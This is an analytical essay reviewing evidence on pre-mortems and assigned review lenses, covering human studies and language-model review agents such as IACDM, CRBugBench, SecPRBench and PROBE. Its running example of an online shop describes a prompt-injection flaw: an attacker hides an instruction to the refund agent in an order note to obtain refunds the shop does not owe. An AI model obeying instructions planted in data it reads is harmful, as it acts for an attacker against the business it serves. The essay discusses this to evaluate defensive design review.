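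Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to give more reasons outside their own control, such as the weather or bad luck. The groups didn't differ in whether they then did anything to improve their results, such as doing research or changing a prediction.

These people were explaining their own failures, so the result applies best to a team that holds a pre-mortem on its own design. The shop's developers might write that the payment company had an outage and leave out that their agent issues a second refund when a payment times out. Reviewers from outside the team have less reason to protect the developers. But an outside cause isn't always an excuse, since a good design should survive an outage. Two of Klein's example pre-mortem reasons, a chief executive's retirement and a change in government policy, were also outside the team's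 control.

### More reasons, or different ones

A 2017 master's thesis at Michigan Technological University, which Veinott supervised, compared pre-mortems with a closer alternative. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task with either a pre-mortem or a prompt to describe the worst-case scenario. The number of reasons or solutions they produced didn't differ significantly between the two methods. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem did produce more reasons. The size of any gain in reasons therefore depends on what the pre-mortem replaces, and a prompt that already makes people think about disaster may provide much of that gain.

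In both experiments, the two methods also led people to different kinds of reasons, which may matter more than the totals. If the wording of the question affects which flaws people miss, half the reviewers could do a pre-mortem and the other half could consider the worst case, with everyone still looking at everything. This would make their misses less alike without creating gaps between lenses. But the reasons would have to include real flaws, and a count of categories doesn't show whether they do.

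The thesis also includes a field experiment with 52 army cadets, who worked in teams on six exercises with little time to plan. Each team used a pre-mortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. Teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate when they used the pre-mortem, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. *Premortem light* (2016), an earlier talk about what seem to be the same exercises, gives the number of cadets as 48 and also reports better plans with the pre-mortem.

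This is better evidence than a confidence rating because the same teams used both methods and spent about the same time on each. It suggests that imagining failure for a few minutes can help people carry out a plan. It doesn't show whether the cadets found more flaws in their plans beforehand or were just more alert during the exercises.

### A torpedo with a known history

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* came closest to counting real failures. According to Collins, the experiment randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Some teams learned to do a pre-mortem and others learned to brainstorm. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

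A panel of senior faculty scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. Pre-mortem teams listed significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both, and they recommended more effective changes. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether teams had identified serious risks that the people on that project had missed. Pre-mortem teams did better at this too.

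This is the best evidence that pre-mortems help people find real failures, because both groups had equal time and some of the failures on the answer key had actually happened. The high-scoring risks are weaker evidence, because a plausible risk may not be real, and counting only the good risks leaves out how many bad ones people listed. The sample is also smaller than it sounds, since 101 people make only about 20 teams.

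Brainstorming may be easy to beat. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which groups produced fewer unique ideas than people brainstorming individually. If Gallop's pre-mortem teams followed Klein's steps, each member first wrote down reasons alone, which might explain the teams' advantage. To test this, members of a third set of teams could have each written answers to "what might go wrong?" alone. A fourth set could have assigned the fuse, the rest of the torpedo and the crew to different members, to compare a pre-mortem with assigned lenses.

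### A pre-mortem first and lenses afterward

Contractors at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina have combined pre-mortems with a review of each part of the project. They hold the pre-mortem early, with members from areas such as engineering, nuclear safety and construction. They can also invite "wild card" members with broad experience but no direct connection to the project. Later, they brainstorm further risks for each element of the project, from design to startup.

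EFCOG examined 39 of these pre-mortems. Participants identified 1,232 risks in sessions of about three hours. Of 425 risks entered in project risk registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and the other 112 from the element reviews. The two sets had similar proportions of serious and minor risks.

The 74% exaggerates the advantage of pre-mortems, because they came first and were credited with every risk that both methods would have found. The 112 later risks are more informative, because they show that the open-ended sessions missed at least a quarter of what eventually went into the registers. But the element reviews may not be the only reason those risks were found. By then the teams knew more about their projects, as EFCOG acknowledges, and a second pre-mortem at the same stage might have found many of them.

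Many of the risks people wrote down may never have reached a project's risk register. The average pre-mortem produced 34 risks. If the registers belong to the 19 projects whose risks EFCOG graded, those projects' pre-mortems would have produced about 650 risks, of which only 313 reached a register. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or problems the team had already solved, but many could have been false alarms.

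Testimony from military red teams also doesn't show whether a pre-mortem finds more than an extra open-ended reviewer would. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a former red team leader recalls a couple of dozen reviews in which a pre-mortem always taught the team something new, but an extra reviewer would usually do that too.

### Pre-mortem prompts for language models

Language models don't risk offending a boss when they criticize a plan, so a pre-mortem can help them only by changing the ideas they generate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a pre-mortem prompt with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions about future events. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred,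 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

The pre-mortem prompt improved the score by 0.008 in the main analysis, where the models' average scores were around 0.21, but the gain was not significant. A simpler analysis gave p = 0.019, which rose to 0.089 after correction for the 37 prompts tested. When the researchers combined the pre-mortem with another prompt about imagined scenarios, forecasts were slightly worse than with the plain request, but this difference was not significant either.

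Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, had more success with what they call premortem reasoning. Before answering a request, the model lists harms its answer could cause, works out their consequences and sets rules for avoiding them. On requests that could lead models to break professional ethics in medicine, finance or law, other language models rated the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5. The average across three small models was 3.22 with no special prompt, 2.62 with an instruction to be safe and 2.19 with the premortem prompt. The last two used similar amounts of text, so longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the gap.

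That is a real benefit from thinking about failure first, but the model considers harms that could happen, whereas a pre-mortem assumes the failure has already happened, so this is probably only half of Klein's method. Kim and colleagues also scored the final answers rather than the lists of harms. A model could list only one of ten harms and still give a safe answer, but finding one in ten would be a poor result for a design reviewer.

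*PreFlect* (2026) tests an agent that criticizes its own plan before acting on it. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, the agent completed 58.2% of tasks, compared with 46.1% for a standard agent using the same model. It completed 50.3% without information about common planning errors, and 51.5% without the ability to change its plan partway through. Most of the gain therefore depended on giving the agent particular errors to look for, which is closer to a checklist than to a pre-mortem, and on giving it a chance to recover from those it missed.

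## Nineteen lenses applied by one language model

*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) also gives a language model a list of things to look for, and tests whether the items duplicate each other. IACDM is a method for building software with a model's help. The model first drafts an architecture, a plan of the software's modules and how they connect. Before anyone writes code, the same model looks for flaws in the architecture through up to nineteen lenses. This works like an assigned review in which one model takes every reviewer's role.

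Moreira argues that a model tends to say yes when asked whether a design is good, and that a general request for criticism gets superficial comments. The experiment doesn't test the second claim, which would matter most to someone choosing between assigned and open-ended review.

### A question for every module

Seven lenses apply to every project: assumptions, architecture, implementability, scientific basis, security, performance and regulation. Eight more apply to systems with particular features, such as a user interface or a dependence on outside services. The last four borrow ideas from control engineering, game theory, linguistics and mechanical engineering. Each lens has a central question, and in the invented online shop some of them might lead to findings like these:

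- Assumptions: "What does this design assume without declaring?" It assumes that the notes customers attach to orders are harmless.
- Security: "How would an attacker exploit this surface with minimum effort?" They would type an instruction to the agent into an order note.
- Architecture: "Can each module be replaced, removed, or tested in isolation?" Nobody can switch off refunds without switching off the whole agent.
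- Game theory: "Do system actors have aligned incentives?" Customers gain from refunds that the shop doesn't owe them.

The model enters its findings in a matrix with a row for each module and a column for each lens. Moreira suggests two rules of thumb for reading it. A module with findings under most lenses should be redesigned instead of patched. If a lens has findings in most modules, one decision has probably caused the same problem throughout.

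A failure that spans several modules has no obvious place in the matrix. The refund attack passes through the order records, the agent's memory and the payment service. The model could enter it under one of them, or split it into three findings that each look minor.

### Every lens turned up something new

Moreira accepts a lens only if it catches some kind of failure that every other lens misses. Many of the nineteen seemed likely to fail this test, given how much the perspectives overlapped in the study by Regnell and colleagues. Moreira fixed the analysis plan before collecting the results.

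The experiment covers twelve software projects with 8 to 12 modules each. Moreira chose them so that every conditional lens would apply to at least three, and discarded seven other projects, mostly because the software that runs the method had changed partway through.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Modules | 130 |
| Findings | 1,100 |
| Distinct defects | 1,029 |
| Average overlap of a lens with the others | 11% |
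| Lowest and highest overlap of a lens | 2% (architecture) and 33% (sustainability) |
| Pairs of lenses with any defect in common | 41 of 171 |
| Highest Jaccard similarity of any pair | 10% (performance and sustainability) |

A lens's overlap appears to be the share of its defects that the model also found under another lens. In every project, each applicable lens led the model to at least one defect that it found under no other lens. Moreira admits that this test is easy to pass, because a lens fails only if the model also found all of its defects under other lenses.

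The plan listed assumptions and architecture as the pair of lenses most likely to overlap, but they turned up no defects in common. Moreira gives this failed prediction more weight than the results that confirmed expectations. The result is only weak evidence about that pair, though, because 130 of the 171 pairs (76%) had no defects in common.

Counting the defects unique to a lens also doesn't establish how many the review would miss without it. If the sustainability lens had been removed, the model might have reported an oversized server under performance instead. A direct test would be to rerun the review without one lens and check which defects disappear. Each version would need several runs, because identical runs can find different defects.

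### When two findings are the same defect

The first two findings in the shop example show why overlap is hard to measure. One is that the design relies on the assumption that order notes are harmless, and the other is that an attacker can hide an instruction in a note. They could count as one defect, because stopping the agent from obeying text in notes would fix both. But they could also count as two, because the assumption could cause trouble without an attacker, such as when the agent takes a customer's joke literally.

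In Moreira's experiment, the model that produced the findings also decided which ones matched. It marked 71 pairs as duplicates, which accounts for the difference between 1,100 and 1,029. Moreira then had three other evaluators match the findings again. They seem to have been language models too, and two were the same model running at different numerical precisions. Moreira removed the lens names and the original matches, renamed the findings and shuffled them to hide which lens had produced each one.

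The strictest count treats two findings as one defect if any evaluator matched them. This leaves 668 defects, 35% fewer than before. This rule may merge too many findings. If one evaluator matched A with B and another matched B with C, all three would count as one defect even if nobody thought A and C were the same.

Every lens still had some unique defects on this reading. The migration lens, for systems that replace or modify an existing one, had the fewest, with three. It applied to four projects, so it had no unique defect left in at least one of them. The evidence that every lens contributed something to the experiment as a whole is therefore fairly robust, but whether each did so in every project depends on how the findings are matched.

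The evaluators often disagreed about individual matches. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.110 to 0.338 for pairs of evaluators, including the original model.

Moreira thinks the evaluators differed mainly in how readily they matched findings, and the published counts partly support this. One evaluator matched 340 of the 51,565 possible pairs, including about 45 (63%) of the 71 that the original model had matched. If both had chosen pairs at random, they would probably have shared at most one. Yet kappa for these two is only about 0.22. Even if the evaluator had matched all 71, kappa would have been just 0.34, because its other 269 matches would still have been pairs that the original model had kept apart.

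The lower-precision model doesn't fit this explanation. It matched 87 pairs, not many more than the original model, but only 17 of them were among the pairs that its full-precision version matched. In any case, how readily an evaluator matches findings matters in an experiment about overlap, because one that matches almost five times as many pairs will usually report much more overlap between lenses.

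Usability researchers have the same difficulty. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) point out in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* that matching helps determine how much methods and evaluators overlap, but has received little attention. In a separate article on how evaluators differ, Hornbæk doesn't assume that a correct matching exists. If there isn't one, an experimenter can at least report the overlap under several matchings, as Moreira did.

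Planting flaws avoids much of the problem, because the experimenter can compare each finding with a list of known flaws instead of with every other finding. Regnell and colleagues had such a list, which may help explain why their perspectives overlapped so much more than Moreira's lenses. Moreira also suggests that one model following explicit criteria may keep lenses more distinct than different people do, or that failures in architectures divide into kinds more neatly than those in requirements documents.

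### Deciding which lenses apply

Moreira considers the rules for choosing lenses the weak part of the method. Each conditional lens has a central question and a trigger that determines whether the model uses the lens. In the first seven projects, the triggers for governance and sustainability never applied, no matter how Moreira rewrote the project descriptions.

The governance lens covered whether people could trace each action in the system to whoever was responsible, but its trigger described an organization with several teams. If a single developer had built the shop's agent, the trigger would have left out this lens, even though the shop would still need to know who had approved a refund.

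Moreira rewrote both triggers during the study, along with the one for user interfaces, which didn't make clear whether a command-line tool counts as having a user interface. With the new wording, governance and sustainability applied to all twelve projects in the final results. The change from none of seven projects to all of twelve suggests that the wording made a large difference, although the two sets of projects were different.

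Four language models then read the architectures and chose lenses without seeing the original choices. They agreed with those choices between 74% and 91% of the time, and most disagreements involved the same six lenses. One model rejected the ethics lens because the system "classifies X.509 certificates, not people". Computers use these certificates to verify each other's identity. The model had followed the lens's trigger, which refers to automated decisions about people, but wrongly rejecting a certificate could still lock someone out of a service they need.

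The right lenses can also change as a design develops. In three of the twelve projects, a revised architecture needed a lens that the first version hadn't.

If a wrong trigger leaves out a lens, the effect is the same as if the organizer had forgotten it, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people won't fully notice the gap. Using all nineteen lenses every time would avoid this. It might not add much work, since seven of the twelve conditional lenses applied to every project anyway, but it would probably produce some irrelevant findings and false alarms.

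### How different would reviews without lenses have been?

Moreira's experiment did not compare the lenses with open-ended or repeated review. People often find different problems even without lenses. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyze the same recordings of people using a product. Of the 93 problems they found, 46% were each found by only one evaluator, and only 20% by all four.

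Experienced evaluators also differ in the problems they report. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), nine experienced professionals who analyzed the same sessions reported, on average, 33% of the problems the group found. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, reports marked differences among both novices and experienced evaluators using the same method. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65%.

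Dong's repeated readings showed that language models also vary from run to run. If Moreira's model had been run nineteen times with identical instructions, each run would probably also have produced a unique finding in at least some projects.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on matching. Moreira's model reported about 92 findings per project. If it had instead picked 92 findings at random from a project's M flaws, with every flaw equally likely each time, it would have found M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^92) distinct flaws on average. Random picking would give as few duplicates as the model marked if each project had about 670 flaws (62 per module), and as many as the strictest reading gives if each had only about 83 (8 per module).

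Sixty-two real flaws per module seems far too many for projects of this size. If the model's own matching is right, something other than chance probably kept the number of duplicates low. On the strictest reading, chance alone could explain it. Because some flaws are easier to find than others, identical runs would probably produce more duplicates than random picks. This comparison may therefore underestimate what the lenses contributed.

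But other factors besides the lenses could have kept duplicates down. If the model could see its earlier findings when it moved to the next lens, it may have avoided repeating them. The method also defines each lens by a kind of failure that no other lens should detect, which may make the model less likely to report a problem under more than one lens. The models that AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy tested did something similar with STRIDE's categories.

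In a fair comparison, the same model would get the same number of calls with an open-ended instruction, and the same evaluators would match both sets of findings. Moreira makes no claim about effort. The projects took 37 hours altogether, but that includes the operator's pauses.

### Whether the findings were real

Moreira reports no check that the 1,100 findings were real problems. The model rated 195 of them critical, but a severity rating doesn't confirm that a problem exists. False findings could make the lenses look better, because a problem the model invents under one lens is less likely to appear under another. They would also make the figure of 670 flaws per project less implausible, since a model can report more problems than a design has.

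Moreira acknowledges that the experiment also doesn't show how many failures all nineteen lenses missed, establish nineteen as the right number of lenses, or rule out a better way to divide them.

A few problems emerged after the critique. One design relied on the software doing one thing at a time, but the underlying framework ran several operations at once. Another was supposed to process data as it arrived, but its memory use grew with the size of the input. Moreira found four cases in which the finished software broke an assumption or ignored an agreed fix. All four came to light by luck, one of them through a timer in an unrelated test, because no part of the method systematically compared the code with the design.

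One model produced every finding, and Moreira, who created the method, was the operator in all twelve projects. Moreira argues that the operator had to know the method well enough to recognize faults in its software. That is a reasonable way to debug a tool, but it doesn't show whether other operators would get similar results. Moreira also proposes testing the hypothesis that the method's benefits will be smaller when independent operators measure them. The project records and matrices are public, so other researchers could start by checking a sample of the findings.

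### Nine personas testing an online shop

In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing*, Hachalli Karanam and Kennady (2025) divided the testing by viewpoint. Committees of three language models operate a website through a browser and vote on what to do next. Each committee plays one of nine personas, including an online shopper, an accessibility tester, a price manipulator and an adversarial attacker. The main test site was a shop the researchers had built with deliberate vulnerabilities.

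The personas overlapped on only about 12% of the bugs. The security personas made most of the detections of two common attacks: SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form, and cross-site scripting, in which someone plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers. The accessibility and user-experience personas found most of the problems with navigation and error messages. Hachalli Karanam and Kennady conclude that varied personas are important for coverage.

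Their study has the same gap as Moreira's. They didn't compare the nine personas with nine committees playing the same persona, or with committees that had no persona. Their plan did include 27 runs for the nine personas, an average of three each. If two runs as the online shopper also had only about 12% of their bugs in common, the personas would not explain the low overlap. The paper also doesn't give the number of bugs behind the 12% or a rule for deciding when two bugs are the same.

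Some of the low overlap may come from how the system records vulnerabilities. It checks what the tester is about to type and logs a finding if the text looks like an attack. The attacker persona can therefore produce a finding by attempting SQL injection, which an ordinary shopper would never type, even if the shop handles the attempt safely. If these logs count toward the 12%, the figure partly measures whether the models kept to their personas.

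There are other reasons for caution. The planned experiments total at least 117 runs, but the results cover 84, although some runs may have served more than one experiment. The reference list also gives the same identifying number to several different works, so some citations must be wrong.

Hachalli Karanam and Kennady did plant bugs in a separate experiment, which let them measure recall and precision. Committees of three found 89% of the 20 planted bugs with a precision of 94%, while a single agent found 75% with a precision of 82%. But the committees used roughly three times as many tokens, and the experiment compared one agent with three, not one persona with another. If each persona had searched for the same 20 bugs, the researchers could have counted how many real bugs only one persona found.

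## Code review agents: repeated runs, assigned sub-agents and different models

Nobody compared Moreira's nineteen lenses or the nine shop personas with open-ended runs of the same model. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a study of code review agents. For one model, they compared identical reviewers with sub-agents that each explored a different direction. The two arrangements cost almost the same.

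### A thousand bugs that people had fixed

These agents review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that its developers merge if they accept them. Yang, He and colleagues built the CRBugBench benchmark from 1,000 pull requests to 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that a person later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge. The rest were merged unnoticed, and the researchers found them by tracing later fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs.

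The agent gets the project as it stood at the time, along with the change, its title and its description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most serious first, and three language models vote on whether each finding describes the known bug. The main score is the share of bugs that appear among the agent's first five findings.

The benchmark uses real bugs, which avoids invented flaws that might happen to suit one method. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and found that 37 were genuine and possible to detect. The benchmark ignores findings about any other problem, whether or not the problem is real, so it measures recall but not false alarms.

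### Identical reviewers and sub-agents

The comparison used gpt-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026. In one arrangement, three or five copies of the model separately reviewed the whole change, and an orchestrator agent combined their findings into one list. In another, the orchestrator decided which directions were worth exploring, sent sub-agents to explore them, and combined their reports.

| Arrangement | Found, of bugs people caught before merging | Found, of bugs people noticed after merging | Cost per review, before / after |
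|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50 / $2.03 |
| One reviewer, asked to be comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.36 / $1.81 |
| Three identical reviewers | 68.0% | 53.6% | $5.14 / $7.48 |
| Five identical reviewers | 70.4% | 53.6% | $8.07 / $11.47 |
| Three different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $5.57 / $6.91 |
| Sub-agents with separate directions | 61.9% | 55.0% | $5.24 / $7.63 |

The sub-agents cost 2% more than three identical reviewers in both halves of the benchmark. Their detection rate was 6.1 percentage points lower for bugs that people had caught before merging and 1.4 points higher for the others. If the two arrangements had reviewed separate sets of 500 changes, each difference would have a margin of error of about six points. The margin is probably smaller because they reviewed the same changes. The first difference is therefore likely to be real, but the second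 could easily be due to chance.

The sub-agents' small lead on the later bugs also disappears if the first ten findings count instead of the first five. Identical reviewers then find 58.0% of those bugs and sub-agents find 56.8%. Both arrangements average between four and five findings per change, so the first ten include nearly everything they found. The sub-agents seem to have ranked these bugs higher without finding more of them. They were also faster, taking about 10 minutes per review compared with 15 to 19.

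The orchestrator chose new directions for these sub-agents on every change, and decided when to call on one, instead of using a fixed set of lenses. It might have sent one to look for security flaws in a change to a login page, and one to follow a single function through the code in another change. A fixed set such as security, privacy and reliability could do worse than this because some lenses might not apply to a given change, or better because the orchestrator couldn't leave out a lens that was already assigned. The experiment shows that this model gained little or nothing from dividing the work in its own way, but doesn't rule out that another division would work better.

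Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, did test a fixed set of lenses. They compared Hydra Reviewer, a system of 18 agents that each comment on one aspect of code quality, with a single agent whose prompt merges all 18 sets of instructions. The single agent did about as well or better at lower cost. Because both systems had the same lenses, the result concerns the effect of splitting them among reviewers and doesn't show whether lenses help at all. It also provides little evidence about recall, because other language models rated the comments for qualities such as clarity, conciseness and accuracy, and nobody counted how many known bugs each system found. The model tested, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024.

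### Combining the lists

If three reviewers each found 65.6% of the bugs and missed them independently, together they would find 96%. The three identical reviewers found 68.0%, or 70.4% if the first ten findings count. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the reviewers missing the same bugs, but the orchestrator seems to have dropped some bugs too.

The evidence for this is in the row for three different models. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three, found 70.0% of the bugs caught before merging when it worked alone, while the pool that included it found 66.8%. A list that keeps every member's findings covers at least as many bugs as its best member's list. A limit of five findings could exclude some, but the pool averaged only 2.9 findings per change, about as many as a single reviewer. Unless Opus did unusually badly in the pool, the orchestrator must have thrown out correct findings.

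The same problem arises when reviewers are assigned separate lenses, and it may be worse. A lens is meant to produce findings that no other reviewer has, but an orchestrator that gives more weight to findings reported by several reviewers will tend to discard these unique ones. Keeping every finding would also keep every specialist's false alarms.

### One reviewer who reports more

The cheapest improvement in the table came from changing the prompt, without adding reviewers. The default prompt encourages the model to report only important findings. Yang, He and colleagues replaced it with one that asks for comprehensive findings. On bugs caught before merging, a single reviewer with the new prompt did slightly better than five pooled reviewers at about a sixth of the cost. On the later bugs, it came within a point of the sub-agents at about a quarter of the cost.

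Findings per change rose from 2.7 to 3.9 in one half of the benchmark and from 3.6 to 5.4 in the other. So the default reviewer may have detected some of the bugs it "missed" but filtered them out as not worth reporting, or it may have stopped searching too early. Either way, an arrangement can raise recall just by lowering reviewers' threshold for reporting. A lens may do this too, since assigning a reviewer to privacy implies that privacy problems are worth reporting. This may explain part of the effect that Braz and colleagues found when they told developers to look for security issues.

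Separating the two effects would require giving the comprehensive prompt to both the sub-agents and the identical reviewers. The prompt may matter less with newer models. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the benchmark, reported about six findings per change by default. Asking it to be comprehensive raised its score by 0.3 points on one half of the benchmark and lowered it by 1.8 points on the other.

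When Opus 5 ran in a program called Claude Code, it started an average of nine sub-agents per review without being asked. In the program that the researchers used for their main tests, it started none, cost much less and found more bugs. The two programs differ in other ways, so the sub-agents may not have caused the worse results in Claude Code.

### The right file and the wrong diagnosis

In CRBugBench, six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their reviews and reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. Dividing a review by location is meant to catch bugs in places where nobody would otherwise have looked, and CRBugBench has few such places.

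Suppose the organizer assigned every file to an agent, so that one always opened the faulty file. If agents still recognized the bug as often as they now do after opening that file, recall would rise from 56.2% to 58.8%. Agents with fewer files might read each one more carefully, which could raise recall further, but that extra gain would have to come from better understanding.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger version of the same pattern in security flaws. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, has 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine widely used programs, including the Firefox browser. Eight models reviewed each change, and a finding counted only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. The table compares the shares they missed with those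 for CRBugBench, which are calculated by subtracting the percentages above from 100%.

| When an agent missed the flaw, it had | CRBugBench | SecPRBench |
|---|---|---|
| never opened a file that contained it | 10% | 1.5% |
| opened such a file but reported nothing there | 35% | 31.0% |
| reported a different problem in such a file | 55% | 67.5% |

The middle figure for SecPRBench combines the 21.6% of misses in which the agent reported nothing and the 9.4% in which it reported problems only in other files.

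One flaw came from a nine-line change to curl, a program that transfers data. After the change, curl could free some memory and then still try to use it. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but four described nearly the opposite fault, a memory leak, in which a program never frees the memory. Splitting the code into smaller pieces would hardly have helped, because every model was already looking at the right nine lines.

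Some ways of dividing code among reviewers by location could make them miss more flaws. The models found 69.6% of the flaws that involved one file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more, and recall also fell as the number of files rose among changes of similar size. In Wasmtime, a program for running code from the web and elsewhere, a change altered how one function expects its callers to number certain tables, but an older caller still used the old numbering. A reviewer who saw only the changed function could judge it correct, and one who saw only the caller would see unchanged code, so finding this boundary failure requires comparing the two.

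The CRBugBench results are consistent with this. Agents had 2.6 times the odds of finding a bug if it was visible from the change alone. Scores dropped by up to 25.5 points on 800 further pull requests from two very large company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in this way.

Agents also take developers' descriptions of code as accurate. In a change to the testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the pull request description both described the intended behavior of a condition. The code did something else, but no model flagged the mismatch. In another project, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code while checking the rest of the file. A reviewer whose lens was to assume that every description is wrong might have caught these bugs. Another option is to make the reviewer run the code, which the agents did in only 8% of their steps.

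Reviewers can also apply the same lens in different ways. Every agent in SecPRBench was already looking for security flaws, and Yang, Yang and colleagues tested two companies' specialized procedures for finding them. OpenAI's Codex Security found 47.5% of the flaws, while the same model without it found 55.8%. Anthropic's Defending Code found 81.5%, compared with 73.8% for the same model without it, but its median cost was about ten times as high. By the rule in *PACE*, the Defending Code result is undetermined, because nobody spent the same amount on repeating the plain review.

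### Dividing a program that is too large to read

Location helps far more when one reviewer can't cover the whole system. *PROBE* took 20 software projects, averaging 57,000 lines of code, and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. It then asked agents to find bugs anywhere in each project. With one session per project, Claude Sonnet 5 reported about four problems in each and found 0.6% of the collected bugs.

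The researchers then divided the files into 740 groups and gave each group its own session. Sonnet 5 now found 5.3% of the bugs, but the cost rose from $94 to $487. *PROBE* doesn't test repeated undivided sessions at the higher cost, but $487 would pay for about five per project. If each found 0.6% of the bugs and no two found the same bug, together they would find about 3%. Dividing the files therefore did better than repeated review could have done for the same money.

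The same calculation is inconclusive for GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model. Dividing the files raised its recall from 0.9% to 5.8%, but also raised the cost from about $1 to $18. For the same money, eighteen undivided sessions could in theory have found up to 16% of the bugs, though their findings would surely have overlapped.

Each session could still open any file in the project, so the assignment gave the agent a focus without cutting it off from the rest. That may be why the assignment worked. The plan of the shop's refund agent has eight elements, and one reviewer can read all of it in a few minutes, so it is more like a pull request than a repository. The shop's complete code might be more like a repository.

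### How much identical runs differ

*PROBE* also shows how much a model's findings vary between identical runs. On average, 57% of the findings from one run of GPT-5.6 Luna appeared in another. For Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, the figure was 63%. If the runs produce the same number of findings, these figures correspond to Jaccard similarities of about 40% and 46%. Song's repeated reviews of short texts had similarities between 52% and 62%.

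About four in ten of the findings from a second run can be new, even with the same instructions. This gives a rough baseline for the two studies that lacked one. No pair of Moreira's lenses had a similarity above 10%, and the shop personas overlapped on about 12% of their bugs. Both figures are far below those for identical runs in *PROBE*, so the lenses and personas probably changed what the models reported. The systems and the rules for matching findings differ too much to estimate the size of that change, and the extra findings may not have been real.

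Pooling repeated runs of one model can find more bugs than a single run of a stronger model. One run of Muse Spark found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs, and five pooled runs found 26.7% for about $820. The best single run by any model, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, found 20.8% and cost $1,185. The five Muse Spark runs would have found 58% if their misses had been independent and the bugs equally hard to find.

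On small programs, repetition seems to add fewer real flaws. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), five configurations of Claude models each searched ten small web applications for vulnerabilities five times with the same prompt. The answer key was the findings of a vulnerability scanner that Snyk sells. Of the 158 distinct model findings that matched the key, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 22 appeared in all five and 80 appeared once.

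How often a finding recurs does not reliably show whether it is real. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert database commands, and Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right and their own tool had missed the flaw. In another, all 25 runs reported the same kind of attack on a function that only prints text to a log, with no database involved. Identical reviewers may agree because they share a mistake. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a finding as a match if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong place.

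Variation between runs can also be larger than the effect an experimenter wants to measure. In a very small experiment reported in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) gave two groups of reviews the same first-round instructions. One group found 15 of 24 planted defects and the other found 20. The second round, which Kwon wanted to test, added only two or three. If only one group had used a lens, an experimenter could have mistaken the five-defect gap for the effect of the lens.

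A lens might be most useful for the kinds of bug that every run neglects, and *PROBE* identifies some of them. Failures to handle a type of input that the program is supposed to support make up 18.0% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, but only 7.7% of what the agents reported. Errors in arithmetic and comparisons make up 9.9% of the fixed bugs and 18.5% of the agents' reports. The pattern was much the same for all the models. A reviewer told to list every kind of input and check how the program handles each would address a measured weakness. Most lenses in the earlier experiments were based on somebody's idea of what a review should cover. Nobody has yet tested a lens chosen to address a measured weakness against another open-ended run.

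### A different model as the second reviewer

An organizer who wants reviewers with different blind spots can change the model instead of the instructions. Song compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models. The material was 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by Opus, in new sessions, matched 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 56.7%, a significant difference (p = 0.006).

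But most of the 14-point gain could come from replacing a weaker reviewer with a stronger one, GPT-5.4. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair matched 56.6%, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.18).

The pair of Opus reviews was also at a disadvantage. Opus's three reviews of the full set matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. Both pairs included the best of these, but the mixed pair combined it with a GPT-5.4 review that matched 64, and the Opus pair with one of the two weaker Opus reviews. The second Opus review added 8 new errors, or between 22% and 28% of those it matched. The GPT-5.4 review added 29, or 45%. So GPT-5.4 probably found some errors that Opus tends to miss, in addition to finding more overall.

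The data have serious problems, which Song describes in unusual detail:

- The original output of the Opus reviews no longer exists, only transcriptions. Song excluded one run of another Opus condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.
- An automatic program matched findings to errors. A finding on the right line could count even if it described the wrong problem, which is the most common kind of miss in SecPRBench.
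- The planted errors have Korean descriptions, and the program looked for shared keywords. In the first run, 20 of the 30 Opus reviews were in English, so it may have given Opus too little credit.
- GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, and there is no record of what that directory contained.

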